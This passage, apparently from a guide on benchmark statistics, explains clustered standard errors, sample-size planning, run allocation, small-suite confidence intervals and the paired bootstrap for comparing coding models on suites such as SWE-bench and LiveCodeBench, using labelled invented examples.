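Take four invented tasks with five mutants each. A catches four more mutants than B on the first task, one more on the second, the same number on the third and one fewer on the fourth. Its lead is 4 mutants out of 20, or 20 points. At that average, A would be one mutant ahead on every task, so the four values of *S* are 3, 0, −1 and −2. Their squares add up to 14, and the standard error is √14 / 20, or 18.7 points. If each mutant counted as its own cluster and the models had differed on only six of them, the same formula would give 11.4 points. (Four clusters are far too few for a real analysis, but the arithmetic is the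 same for 500.)

Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors using Anthropic models on three suites. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column below gives the number of questions divided by the design effect, which is the square of the ratio of the clustered to the ordinary standard error.

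| Suite | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Worth in independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

Of the three suites, MGSM is the closest to one with ten mutants per task, and its ratio implies a correlation of about 0.28. None of them tests coding, and all the figures are for single scores. The ratio for a paired difference could be much smaller, so evaluators can't apply a threefold inflation to coding leads. They should calculate the clustered error from their own results.

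Published work on mutants often gets part of the statistical analysis right. Honarvar and colleagues reduce each model's answers to one score per template, so they compare 60 scores rather than 30,000 answers. But they use the Mann–Whitney test, which does not pair the models' scores on the same template. Sun and colleagues keep the pairing by comparing models task by task with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

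Sun and colleagues compute their confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks, a method explained in the section on the bootstrap. This should allow for clustering, but the intervals are surprisingly narrow. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to improve incomplete tests, it caught 81.2% of the mutants that the original tests had missed, with an interval from 79.3% to 82.9%. Even if all 1,664 mutants counted and were independent, the interval would be about as wide, from 79.3% to 83.0%. The same is roughly true of the other six models.

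So either mutants of the same task were almost uncorrelated, even though they were all run against the same tests, or the calculation did not group the mutants by task. With a correlation of 0.5, Claude's interval would run from about 78% to 84%. Its 7-point lead over the runner-up, Kimi K2, would probably hold, but some smaller gaps in the ranking might not.

Sun and colleagues give every mutant equal weight in their average, so a task with five mutants counts for more than a task with three. Averaging within each task first gives every task equal weight, as the pass rate in the running example does. Either is reasonable, but evaluators have to calculate the standard error for the average they report.

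### Tasks from the same repository

Ordinary tasks also cluster by project. Of the 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench, 850 come from the web framework Django, 386 from the mathematics library SymPy and 11 from Flask, another web framework. In SWE-bench Verified, 231 of the 500 tasks come from Django and one comes from Flask.

Tasks from one project share a codebase, coding style and testing system. A model that has learned Django's conventions well should have an advantage on many of those 231 tasks. Sun and colleagues found that tests written for tasks that used the same library often had the same defects. They decided against publishing counts of each kind of failure because the libraries were so unevenly represented.

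When clusters differ in size, the *M* in the design effect is the size of each task's project, averaged over all tasks, so large projects count more. This average is 129 for SWE-bench Verified and 451 for the original suite. If paired differences within a project had a correlation of even 0.01, the 500 tasks in Verified would be equivalent to about 219 independent ones, and the 2,294 in the original suite to about 417.

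Wang's figures for SWE-bench Verified, given earlier, put a rough upper limit on this correlation. Each task has its own run, so run noise isn't correlated between tasks from the same project. Only the task part can be, and it accounts for about 1.3% of the variance of the paired difference for a typical pair of models. If all of the task part came from differences between projects, the correlation would be 0.013 and the standard error of a one-run lead would rise from 1.9 points to about 3.1. The limit would be higher for rival products if their task part is larger.

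This correction is necessary for a claim about which model would do better on other Python projects, because 12 projects are a small sample of those. It is unnecessary if the claim covers only further problems from the same 12 projects, in the same proportions.

With so few projects, the clustered formula becomes unreliable. If all tasks came from one project, the differences from the average would add up to zero and the formula would give a standard error of zero. A suite that takes nearly half its tasks from Django partly has this problem, so the formula will tend to understate the error. A simple additional check is to calculate A's lead separately for Django and for the other projects. If A leads only on Django, the overall lead is weak evidence about other codebases.

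### How many mutants give a stable mutation score

Long before language models wrote tests, software testers had to decide how many mutants to use. A large program can have hundreds of thousands of mutants, and running the tests on all of them takes too long, so testers often draw a random sample.

The standard error formula for a pass rate also gives the size of that sample. The interval is widest when the tests kill half the mutants. In that case, about 96 mutants give a 95% interval of ±10 percentage points, 385 give ±5, 1,000 give ±3.1 and 9,604 give ±1. These numbers hardly depend on the size of the program.

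In *How Hard Does Mutation Analysis Have to Be, Anyway?* (2015), Gopinath and colleagues argued from theory and experiments that a small sample of constant size gives nearly the same result as a full analysis, however large the program and however similar its mutants. In *On the Limits of Mutation Reduction Strategies* (2016), Gopinath and colleagues found that the other methods testers have tried for choosing mutants have little room to improve on random sampling. On real open-source programs, even perfect advance knowledge of which tests kill which mutants would improve on random sampling by only about 13% on average.

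These results are about one program and one fixed set of tests. Each mutant in the full list is either killed or not, so the only uncertainty comes from which mutants the tester sampled. Similarity between mutants is not a problem, because the aim is to estimate the share of that list that the tests kill. A developer who wants to know how good their project's tests are can rely on such a sample.

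A comparison of two models also has to account for chance in which tests each model wrote on a given run and which programs the suite included. Adding more mutants of the same programs doesn't reduce either source of error. In the invented example, where one set of tests is run against all the mutants of a task, going from 10 mutants per task to 1,000 lowers the standard error of A's lead only from 3.6 points to 3.5. If the suite had a single program with 10,000 mutants, the mutation score of each model's tests would be accurate to within a point, but the standard error of A's lead over B on programs of this kind would still be about 35 points.

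## Choosing the numbers of tasks, mutants and runs

An evaluator can work out before the first run how large a lead a comparison will be able to detect. The 2.8 rule goes from a standard error to a detectable difference. Planning goes the other way, from the difference that matters to the number of tasks needed to find it. Miller gives the formula:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × (*ω*² + *σ*²(A) / *K*(A) + *σ*²(B) / *K*(B)) / *δ*²

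- *n* is the number of tasks.
- *δ* is the smallest true difference between the models that the evaluator wants to be able to find.
- *z*₁ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level and *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. The square of their sum is about 7.85.
- *ω*² is the variance of the true difference from task to task, or task variance for short.
- *σ*²(A) and *σ*²(B) are the two models' run variances.
- *K*(A) and *K*(B) are the numbers of runs each model makes at each task.

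The formula assumes a paired analysis and unrelated tasks. If the tasks come in clusters, the variances must account for the clustering, which multiplies *n* by the design effect.

Miller's first example has no run noise, because the evaluator uses the probability a model gives to the right answer instead of asking for an answer. With *ω*² = 1/9, detecting a 3-point difference takes 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03², or 969 questions. He therefore suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. In his second example, the suite has 198 questions and each model has a run variance of 1/6. Solving the formula for *δ*, he finds that going from one run per question to ten cuts the detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited runs would reduce it only to 6.6.

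Both examples repeat the mistake in his pairing calculation mentioned earlier. His assumptions give *ω*² = 1/12, not 1/9. With that value, the answer to the first example is 727 questions, and the answer to the second falls from 12.9 points to 6.8.

The advice to have 1,000 questions doesn't suit coding agents well, because an evaluator can't directly measure an agent's chance of producing a working patch. In the running example, with a task variance of 0.04 and a run variance of 0.10 for each model, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 2,100 tasks if each model attempts each task once, or about 700 if each model attempts each task five times.

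### What current suites can detect

The table below applies the formula to the running example and to the sizes of real suites. For LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, it uses a size of 880 problems, the number used in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026). Every calculation uses the invented variances, and the claim is about tasks of this kind.

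| Detectable difference, in points | Tasks | One run each | Five runs each | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 100 | 13.7 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 10.7 | 6.2 | 4.4 |
| SWE Atlas | 284 | 8.1 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified; invented example | 500 | 6.1 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 880 | 4.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| To find 2 points with five runs | 1,570 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
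| SWE-bench, original | 2,294 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| To find 2 points with one run | 4,700 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The detectable difference for a real pair of models will be somewhat smaller or larger than this. The typical paired errors that Wang measured, with one run each, imply detectable differences of 5.3 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.2 on SWE-bench Pro. Zhou and colleagues report that with 99 LeetCode problems and five runs, they could not detect a difference of less than about 5 points between two wordings of the prompt. The table gives nearly 8 points for a suite of that size, but they compared each model with itself at a low temperature, which reduced the noise. None of these figures holds when the models solve nearly all the tasks, because too few tasks then separate them.

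Many published leads are much smaller than any difference in the table. Adjacent entries in the top thirty on SWE-bench Verified are typically one task, or 0.2 points, apart. An evaluator running each entry once would need about 240,000 tasks to detect a true difference that small, given how often adjacent entries usually disagree.

If the suite is fixed, the same formula gives the number of runs. With 500 tasks and the invented variances, each model needs 12 runs per task to detect a 3-point difference. Adding runs cannot make a 2-point difference detectable, because task noise alone sets a limit of 2.5 points.

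The two models do not need the same number of runs. For a given budget, the error is smallest when each model's number of runs is proportional to the square root of the ratio of its run variance to its price per run. If the run variances are equal and B costs a quarter as much per run as A, B should get twice as many runs. An evaluator who already has ten runs of an old model can set *K*(B) = 10 in the formula and spend the whole budget on the new one.

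### Where the variances come from

The formula requires variances that nobody knows before the experiment. Card and colleagues suggest three sources for estimating them: the same models' results on other data of the same kind, a trend fitted to past comparisons, or, failing both, a moderate assumption. The first worked well for systems on the leaderboard of SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, where the rate at which two systems agreed on the practice data almost perfectly predicted their agreement rate on the test data (a correlation of 0.99). With one run per task, the evaluator needs only the agreement rate to estimate the variance. If two models are likely to agree on 75% of tasks and differ by 5 points, the variance of the paired difference is about 0.25, as in the invented 100-task comparison.

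They also recommend finding power by simulation, which works for small suites and for tests with no simple power formula. The evaluator assumes a lead and an agreement rate, generates thousands of sets of results that fit them, and applies the planned test to each set. The power is the share of sets in which the test finds a significant difference in the right direction. Since the assumptions are guesses, the evaluator should repeat this for a range of leads and agreement rates.

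The *evalci* library from Chandrahas calculates how many items are needed to detect a given gap, but its default formula may not suit a paired comparison because it treats the two models' results as unrelated. In the running example, the formula would give about 1,500 tasks to find a 5-point difference, while a paired analysis needs about 750. The library also has a simulation option that allows for shared difficulty, though Chandrahas describes its correlation setting as only indicative.

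For coding agents, the best way to estimate how much scores vary is usually a pilot, a small trial with at least two runs per task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a task on which a change to an agent appeared to raise the score by 0.300. When the evaluators reran both versions, each scored 0.800 on every repeat. A pilot would have shown how much scores on that task could vary between runs of the same agent.

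Pilots are imprecise, though. Zhou and colleagues tested small pilots for estimating the ratio of run variance to task variance in a single model's score. They took two or three runs on half their problems and compared the resulting ratio with that of the other half. The median ratio in their data is 0.34, and the pilot estimates were off by 0.18 to 0.27 on average. With five runs, the error was still 0.16, because most of it came from having only about fifty problems. When tasks come in clusters, Miller advises drawing whole clusters for the pilot, because single tasks picked from many clusters can't be used to estimate how strongly scores on related tasks are correlated.

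### When tasks and runs both cost money

Adding a task means finding it, building its environment and checking its tests, and each run uses computing time. Let *T* be the task variance of the paired difference and *R* the sum of the two models' run variances. Let *c*(task) be the cost of adding a task and *c*(run) the cost of a paired run, which is one run by each model. A comparison with *N* tasks and *K* paired runs per task then costs *N* × (*c*(task) + *K* × *c*(run)), and the mean paired difference has a variance of (*T* + *R*/*K*) / *N*.

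Multiplying the cost by the variance removes *N*:

cost × variance = *T* × *c*(task) + *R* × *c*(run) + *K* × *T* × *c*(run) + *R* × *c*(task) / *K*.

Whichever *K* makes this product smallest gives the most precision for any budget. The first two terms don't depend on *K*. The third grows with *K* and the fourth shrinks, and since their product is constant, their sum is smallest when they are equal. Setting them equal gives

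best *K* = √[(*R* / *T*) × (*c*(task) / *c*(run))].

In the running example *R*/*T* is 0.20/0.04 = 5.

Suppose first that adding a task takes no work beyond running it, as when an evaluator draws tasks from a suite too large to run in full. The formula then gives zero runs per task, so the best choice is the minimum, one. With 2,500 paired runs in total, one run on each of 2,500 tasks can detect a difference as small as 2.7 points. Five runs on each of 500 tasks can detect 3.5 points, and ten runs on each of 250 tasks can detect 4.3.

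Now suppose that a new task costs as much as 20 paired runs. The best number of runs is √(5 × 20) = 10. A budget worth 15,000 paired runs then buys these designs:

| Invented example: runs per task by each model | Tasks the budget allows | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 714 | 5.1 points |
| 3 | 652 | 3.6 points |
| 5 | 600 | 3.2 points |
| 10 | 500 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 375 | 3.2 points |

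Any number of runs from five to twenty is nearly as good as ten, so the evaluator needs only a rough estimate of the costs. A single run is a poor choice here because the evaluator learns little from an expensive task.

Zhou and colleagues derive the same formula for one model's score. For their typical model, the run variance is only 0.28 times the task variance, so five runs per task are best only when a new task costs as much as about 88 runs. But in the running example, five runs are best once a new task costs as much as five paired runs. The results differ because pairing removes most of the task variance and none of the run variance. An evaluator who takes the number of runs from a study of single scores will therefore run each task too few times when comparing two models.

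### Adding mutants

A rewritten version of an existing task is cheaper than a new task and provides more information than another run of the same version. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, prove the second point for a single task. Suppose an evaluator has *R* runs to spend on versions of it, with *K* runs on each version. The variance of the average is

(*K* × variance between versions + average run variance) / *R*.

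It rises with *K*, so each run should use a new version. Repeating a run on the same version samples only the variation between runs, while using a new version also samples the variation between versions.

They planned their own experiment this way. They took 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro and rewrote each codebase in 20 ways that left its behaviour unchanged, for example by renaming variables, swapping the branches of a condition or inserting code that never runs. An agent attempted each original 20 times and each rewritten version once. The pass rate changed significantly in six of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the largest drop was 6.7 points. With 20 runs on each side, they could detect only changes of about 25 points or more in the pass rate for any one task. Only 14 of 432 such comparisons showed a change that large, fewer than the 22 or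 so that a test at the 5% level may produce by chance, so they can't tell with confidence which tasks the rewriting made harder. The intervals also apply only to these 54 tasks.

A comparison of two models has to balance mutants against tasks as well. With a fresh run for every mutant, the mutant variance joins the run variance in the cost formula:

best number of mutants = √[((*V*(mutant) + *V*(run)) / *V*(task)) × (*c*(task) / (*c*(mutant) + *c*(run)))].

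The running example splits the 0.04 evenly between tasks and mutants, so the first ratio is (0.02 + 0.20) / 0.02 = 11. If a new task still uses as much of the budget as 20 paired runs and rewriting uses none, the formula gives about 15 mutants per task with one run each. The budget of 15,000 is then enough for 428 tasks and can detect a difference of 2.5 points, compared with 3.1 for ten runs per unaltered task. This gain depends on the models' true difference varying between versions of a task. If it doesn't, *V*(mutant) is zero and running a new mutant improves precision only as much as another run on the same version.

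The calculation changes when each set of tests is run against all the mutants of a task, because extra mutants then cost almost nothing to run but don't reduce the random variation the mutants share. With 500 tasks, ten sets of tests per task from each model and the variances invented earlier, the detectable difference is 3.1 points with one mutant per task, 2.5 with three, 2.3 with ten and 2.2 with an unlimited number. Three good mutants per task, about as many as *SWE-Mutation* has, give most of the benefit, so any further money is better spent on new tasks.

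### Dividing runs within a fixed suite

Often the suite is fixed, the claim is about that suite, and the evaluator can choose only how to divide the runs among the tasks. Giving every task the same number of runs is simple, but it wastes runs on tasks that the model always passes or always fails, where repeats add no information. The best allocation, known as Neyman allocation, makes the number of runs on a task proportional to √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the model's chance of passing. In the running example, only 40% of the tasks have any run variance. An evaluator who knew which ones could put nearly all the runs there and cut the run part of the error variance by about 60%.

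*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates *p* from a short pilot on every task, then gives more runs to the tasks that look noisy. Its statistical model shares information between tasks, so a task that passes three runs out of three is not treated as certain to pass. The paper tests the method on 107 combinations of a model and a group of problems, including LiveCodeBench, using 1,024 recorded answers to each problem. On average, the method reduced the variance by 12.8% compared with equal allocation on a budget of 8 runs per task, and by 33.6% on a budget of 64. Perfect knowledge of *p* would have reduced it by about 60%, as in the running example.

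Pooling the pilot runs with the later runs would make easy tasks look easier than they are. A model that passes a task 80% of the time will pass all three pilot runs about half the time. Because those results don't vary, the task then gets few further runs to correct its perfect score, whereas a task with mixed results gets many. Shen and colleagues avoid this bias by averaging the pilot and later runs separately and fixing the weight of each average in advance. They did not test budgets below 8 runs per task, and most teams evaluating coding agents cannot afford that many.

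Cheng and colleagues consider tighter budgets, where the evaluator can run each task only once or twice. One run per task may estimate the score accurately, but the evaluator can't tell how accurately without knowing whether a second run would have agreed. They repeat a random selection of the tasks and count how often the two runs disagree.

They tested it on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, with five outcomes for each of 880 problems from each of 16 model configurations. For each configuration, they estimated the average of all 4,400 outcomes from a sample of 1,100. The new method sampled one random outcome for every problem and a second for 220 randomly chosen problems. The alternative drew all 1,100 at random, regardless of problem, and computed a 95% interval from the number of passes. The new interval was narrower in 15 of the 16 configurations, and the median reduction was 30.6%.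 It was 5% wider for DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview.

The less often runs of the same problem disagree, the smaller the error from using one run per problem. If two of a problem's five outcomes differ with probability *q* on average, the variance of an estimate from one run per problem is *q* / 2,200 in this set-up. With *q* at 5%, the standard error is 0.5 points. A random draw of 1,100 outcomes has a standard error of about 1.3 points when the model passes half of them, because the estimate also depends on which problems happen to be drawn more often.

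The intervals were wider than expected from the 0.5-point figure because the method has to estimate *q* from 220 pairs and guarantees 95% coverage for every possible pattern of outcomes. In the replays at this budget, its intervals contained the right value at least 99.8% of the time. The estimate itself improved more than the intervals did, with a median reduction of 87% in its average squared error. Most of that reduction came from covering every problem once. The repeats let the evaluator report intervals that reflect some of the added precision.

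The interval covers only the average the evaluator would have got from all 4,400 recorded outcomes of one model. It does not cover fresh runs on the same problems, other problems, or the difference between two models. Cheng and colleagues show how to extend it to fresh runs with a cautious bound. With 4,400 outcomes, this adds about 2 points to each side if the evaluator accepts a further 5% chance of error. The original interval for the median configuration was about 2 points on each side, so the extension roughly doubles it.

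The gain also does not extend to every kind of score. When the score was based on up to two attempts by a coding agent, as in pass@2, the method gave narrower intervals in only 6 of 144 conditions. The method suits a team that wants to find out with little testing whether one model clears a threshold on a large suite of single-answer problems.

### A complete plan

In this invented plan, a company wants to know whether model A or model B is better at fixing bugs in Python projects like its own. It would switch models for a gain of 3 points. A run costs $2, so a paired run costs $4. Collecting and checking a new task costs $80, as much as 20 paired runs. The company takes each task from a different project to keep the tasks unrelated.

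In the pilot, two models each attempt 100 tasks three times. Each model passes some runs and fails others on 30 of the tasks, so each has a run variance of 30 × 1/3 ÷ 100 = 0.10. The difference between the two models' three-run averages has a variance across tasks of 0.107. The two run variances add up to 0.20, and averaging over three runs divides this by three, so run noise accounts for 0.067 of the 0.107. The remaining 0.04 is the task variance.

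The cost formula gives √(0.20/0.04 × 20) = 10 runs. The sample-size formula then gives 7.85 × (0.04 + 0.20/10) / 0.03² = 523 tasks, which the company rounds up to 525. The company can count the pilot tasks and runs towards the total because it has used them only to estimate variances and has not looked at which model was ahead. The evaluation takes 10,500 attempts and costs $63,000. With one run per task, achieving the same power would require about 2,100 tasks and $176,000.

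Before the main runs start, the company writes down the analysis:

- Both models use the same scaffold, tools and time limit.
- A model's score on a task is the share of its ten runs that pass. The result is the average paired difference over tasks, with its paired standard error and 95% interval.
- A timeout counts as a failure. The evaluators repeat a run if their own server crashed.
- If a task's tests turn out to be faulty, the evaluators drop the task for both models, and they decide this without seeing the scores.
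- Nobody looks at the lead until all the runs are complete, because stopping early needs different rules.
- If the interval lies entirely above or below zero, the company chooses the better model. If it includes zero but excludes a 3-point lead either way, the company chooses the cheaper one. If it includes both zero and a 3-point lead, the result is inconclusive.

The interval should extend about 2.1 points on each side of the measured lead. A lead of half a point would give an interval from −1.6 to 2.6 points, which would rule out a 3-point gain.

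All this depends on the pilot. With 100 tasks and three runs, the estimate of the run variance is typically off by about an eighth, but the estimate of the task variance is typically off by about 0.02, which is half its value. This table shows how the finished design would perform if the true variances were half as large again as the pilot suggested, or half as large:

| Invented plan: 525 tasks, ten runs each | Detectable difference | Chance of finding a true 3-point lead |
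|---|---|---|
| Pilot correct | 3.0 points | 80% |
| Both variances 50% higher | 3.7 points | 63% |
| Only the task variance 50% higher | 3.5 points | 68% |
| Only the run variance 50% higher | 3.2 points | 74% |
| Only the run variance 50% lower | 2.7 points | 87% |
| Only the task variance 50% lower | 2.4 points | 93% |
| Both variances 50% lower | 2.1 points | 98% |

Errors in the pilot's variance estimates do not produce more false positives, because the final standard error comes from the full results, but they do change the chance of missing a real difference. Ten runs is a fairly safe choice. Even if one variance estimate is 50% too high and the other 50% too low, using the best number of runs instead would save at most about 8% of the budget.

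The number of tasks is the weak point because it depends on the variances estimated in the pilot. The company can protect itself by estimating them again after 300 tasks, still without looking at the lead. If both are 50% higher than in the pilot, it needs about 785 tasks instead of 525 to keep 80% power, which costs about $31,000 more. If it can't afford the extra tasks, it knows before seeing the result that a 3-point lead has only a 63% chance of being detected.

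## Confidence intervals and the bootstrap on small suites

Suppose a model passes all 30 tasks in a small suite. Its observed pass rate *p* is 100%, so the variance *p*(1 − *p*) is zero, and the usual interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from 100% to 100%. This interval excludes a true pass rate of 95%, even though a model with that rate would pass all 30 tasks 21% of the time.

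If the model passes 29 of the 30 tasks, the usual interval runs from 90.2% to 103.1%, which includes impossible pass rates. The upper limit also exceeds 100% when the model fails two or three tasks. The formula is inaccurate near 0% and 100% because it estimates the variance from the observed pass rate, which is unreliable when there are few failures or none.

### Three intervals for small suites

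The Wilson interval, from 1927, contains every pass rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one. The standard error here comes from the candidate rate *θ*, not from the observed rate. With 30 passes out of 30, the lower limit solves

1 − *θ* = 1.96 × √(*θ*(1 − *θ*) / 30).

Squaring both sides and cancelling 1 − *θ* gives 1 − *θ* = 3.84*θ* / 30, so the lower limit is *θ* = 30 / 33.84, or 88.6%. The upper limit is 100%. The centre of a 95% Wilson interval is (passes + 1.92) / (tasks + 3.84), as if the model had attempted about four more tasks and passed half of them.

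The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, contains every pass rate that an exact test would not reject. When a model passes all 30 tasks, the lower limit is the pass rate at which it would do so only 2.5% of the time. Solving *θ*³⁰ = 0.025 gives 88.4%, and the upper limit is again 100%.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which states how plausible each pass rate was before the test. A uniform prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After 30 passes and no failures, the probability that the true rate is below *θ* is *θ*³¹. This equals 2.5% at *θ* = 88.8% and 97.5% at *θ* = 99.9%, so the interval runs from 88.8% to 99.9%. (For other results the limits come from the beta distribution with parameters 1 + passes and 1 + failures, which standard software provides.)

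| Invented result | Usual | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 30 | 100 to 100 | 88.6 to 100 | 88.4 to 100 | 88.8 to 99.9 |
| 29 of 30 | 90.2 to 103.1 | 83.3 to 99.4 | 82.8 to 99.9 | 83.3 to 99.2 |
| 18 of 30 | 42.5 to 77.5 | 42.3 to 75.4 | 40.6 to 77.3 | 42.2 to 75.5 |
| 315 of 500 | 58.8 to 67.2 | 58.7 to 67.1 | 58.6 to 67.2 | 58.7 to 67.1 |

All of these intervals assume unrelated tasks with one run each. Six tasks with five runs each also give 30 results, but none of the formulas in the table suits them.

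### How often the intervals contain the true value

Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on simulated results, where they knew the true pass rates. In each experiment they drew 100 sets of true values. For each set they simulated 200 evaluations at each suite size of 3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks, for a total of 80,000. They then built intervals at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true value.

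For one model on unrelated tasks, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time at 100 tasks. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of their stated coverage. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage even on small suites, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

The 92.5% figure is an average over true pass rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and coverage is much lower near the extremes. With 100 tasks, the usual 95% interval contains the true pass rate 94.3% of the time if that rate is 50%, but only about 80% of the time if it is 97%.

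In the experiment with related questions, each cluster had its own pass rate, scattered around the model's overall rate. Intervals from Miller's clustered formula had coverage below the intended level on small suites. Only a Bayesian interval based on the same model of clustering had the right coverage at every suite size. In paired comparisons, all the non-Bayesian intervals, including the paired version of the usual one, had coverage well below the intended level on the smallest suites.

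Bowyer and colleagues mostly drew the true values from the same priors they used to compute the Bayesian intervals, which gave those intervals an advantage. Under that condition, a 95% Bayesian interval is mathematically guaranteed to contain the true value 95% of the time on average. They also tried true values that did not match the prior, and Bayesian coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the usual formula. The Wilson interval's good coverage is more persuasive because it does not use a prior.

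The paired experiment also differs from most comparisons of leading models because it draws each model's true pass rate separately, which puts the two rates 33 points apart on average. Its results show that the usual interval is unsafe with 10 tasks, but they are weaker evidence about comparisons of closely matched models on 100 tasks.

### Where the two camps agree

Miller recommends the usual formula for any suite with "a large number of questions". Bowyer and colleagues accept it for suites with thousands of questions and advise against it below a few hundred. They deliberately give no exact threshold because the number of tasks needed depends on the case.

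For a single pass rate of 63% on 500 tasks, the usual and Wilson intervals differ by about a tenth of a point at each end. If a model passes 137 of 164 tasks, the size of HumanEval, the usual interval is 77.9% to 89.2% and the Wilson interval is 77.1% to 88.4%. A difference of less than a point seldom changes a conclusion. At 485 passes out of 500, the intervals are 95.5% to 98.5% and 95.1% to 98.2%. This gap is under half a point, but it matters more because the failure rate is only 3%.

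The two sides agree from about 500 tasks upwards unless the pass rate is extreme, and nearly agree at 100 to 200. Bowyer and colleagues have the better argument about smaller suites. The Wilson interval is no harder to compute and no worse on large suites, so an evaluator reporting one model's pass rate from one run per task can always use it.

For a difference between two models, the number of tasks on which they disagree matters more than the size of the suite. In the invented example with 100 tasks, A alone solves 15 tasks and B alone solves 10, and the usual paired interval for A's lead is −4.8 to 14.8 points. A Bayesian interval with a uniform prior over the four cells of the two-by-two table is −4.9 to 14.5 points. When the models disagree on only a handful of tasks, the exact test is still the safer choice.

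### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates the error by simulation instead of a formula. The evaluator treats the tasks in the suite as a stand-in for the whole population of tasks, and draws new suites from them. For two models on 100 tasks, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw 100 tasks at random from the suite, putting each one back before the next draw. Some tasks will come up several times, and about 37 will not come up at all.
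2. For each task drawn, take both A's result and B's result.
3. Compute A's lead on this resampled suite.
4. Repeat the first three steps 10,000 times.

The standard deviation of the 10,000 leads is the bootstrap standard error. The range from their 2.5th to 97.5th percentile is a 95% interval, called a percentile interval. In the invented example, the standard error is 5.0 points and the interval runs from about −5 to 15, almost the same as the formula gives.

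The second step makes the comparison paired. Drawing separate sets of tasks for A and B would give the unpaired standard error of 6.9 points. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) resampled SWE-bench Verified for 173 models at once and kept all the models' results on each task together, which preserves any correlation between two models' results.

The evaluator can also compute a p-value from the resamples by taking the share in which A is not ahead and the share in which B is not ahead, and doubling the smaller one. If either share is zero, the p-value is also zero. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) marks these zeros with an asterisk and explains that they mean only that none of the 5,000 resamples counted toward that share.

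Wang shows that the bootstrap and the sign test, of which McNemar's test is a version, nearly always agree because they give almost the same variance for one model's lead over another. If model A wins 15 disagreements and model B wins 10, the variance of A's lead, counted in tasks, is 24.75 under the bootstrap and 25 under the sign test. But the bootstrap distribution is centred on the observed lead and the sign test's is centred on zero, which can matter in a close case. In one comparison of AI workflows in *The Organization of Inference* (2026), the bootstrap interval ran from −0.158 to −0.008, which excludes zero, but a related test that randomly flips the signs of the paired differences gave a p-value of 0.056. Such a result is borderline whichever method the evaluator planned to use.

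With mutants, the evaluator has to draw whole tasks, each with all its mutants and both models' results on them. Drawing mutants one at a time would treat them as independent, which gave a standard error of 1.5 points instead of 3.6 in the earlier example with ten mutants per task. *Beyond Detection* (2026) follows the same rule in research on defence against AI-written scams. Its test scenarios belong to 20 families, each with several variants. Every resample draws 20 families with all their variants, and the same draws are used for every model.

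### What to draw when there are several runs

With five runs per task, the evaluator can resample tasks, runs or both. The resulting intervals account for different sources of variation and can be very different. In the invented 500-task example with five runs, task noise and run noise each contribute 0.04 to the variance of a paired difference.

| Invented example: 500 tasks, five runs by each model | Variance per task | Standard error of A's lead | Coverage of a "95%" interval for tasks of this kind |
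|---|---|---|---|
| Draw tasks and keep all their runs | 0.080 | 1.3 points | 95% |
| Draw tasks, then draw runs within each | 0.112 | 1.5 points | 98% |
| Keep the 500 tasks and draw runs within each | 0.032 | 0.8 points | 78% |

Resampling only the tasks is right for a claim about ability. Each model's average over five runs on a task already includes some random variation between runs, so the differences between tasks reflect both that variation and the choice of tasks.

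If the evaluator also resamples runs within each task, the run noise is counted twice. The second count adds 0.032, not 0.04, because the variance of five runs around their own average is expected to be only four fifths of the true variance. The standard error becomes √(0.112 / 0.080) = 1.18 times as large as it should be. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a two-stage scheme of this kind, resampling 53 groups of results and then the cases within each group. Such a scheme makes intervals too wide rather than too narrow, and the excess is small when each group contains many cases.

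A bootstrap that resamples only runs leaves out task noise, so its standard error is 63% of the correct value for a claim about ability. It is also slightly too small for a claim about these 500 tasks, where the correct value is 0.9 points. Multiplying the variance by *K* / (*K* − 1), where *K* is the number of runs per task, corrects this second error. The correction doesn't work with one run per task, because every draw returns the same result and the standard error is zero.

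A bootstrap can resample tasks even when each task was run only once. Each result already includes random variation from its run, so the interval reflects run noise as well as the choice of tasks. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests agents at tuning machine-learning systems, ran some agents only once. It warns that their intervals reflect the composition of the suite and not variation between runs, but they reflect both.

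### What resampling cannot repair

The bootstrap only resamples results the evaluator already has, so if a small suite happens to lack hard tasks, every resample will lack them too.

Bootstrap intervals are also too narrow when there are few tasks. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, gives 90% intervals for its leaderboard by resampling 14 tasks. Even if task scores were normally distributed, such intervals would contain the true average only about 86% of the time. With five tasks, a 95% percentile interval would contain it about 85% of the time. More resamples do not help, because they only reduce simulation error.

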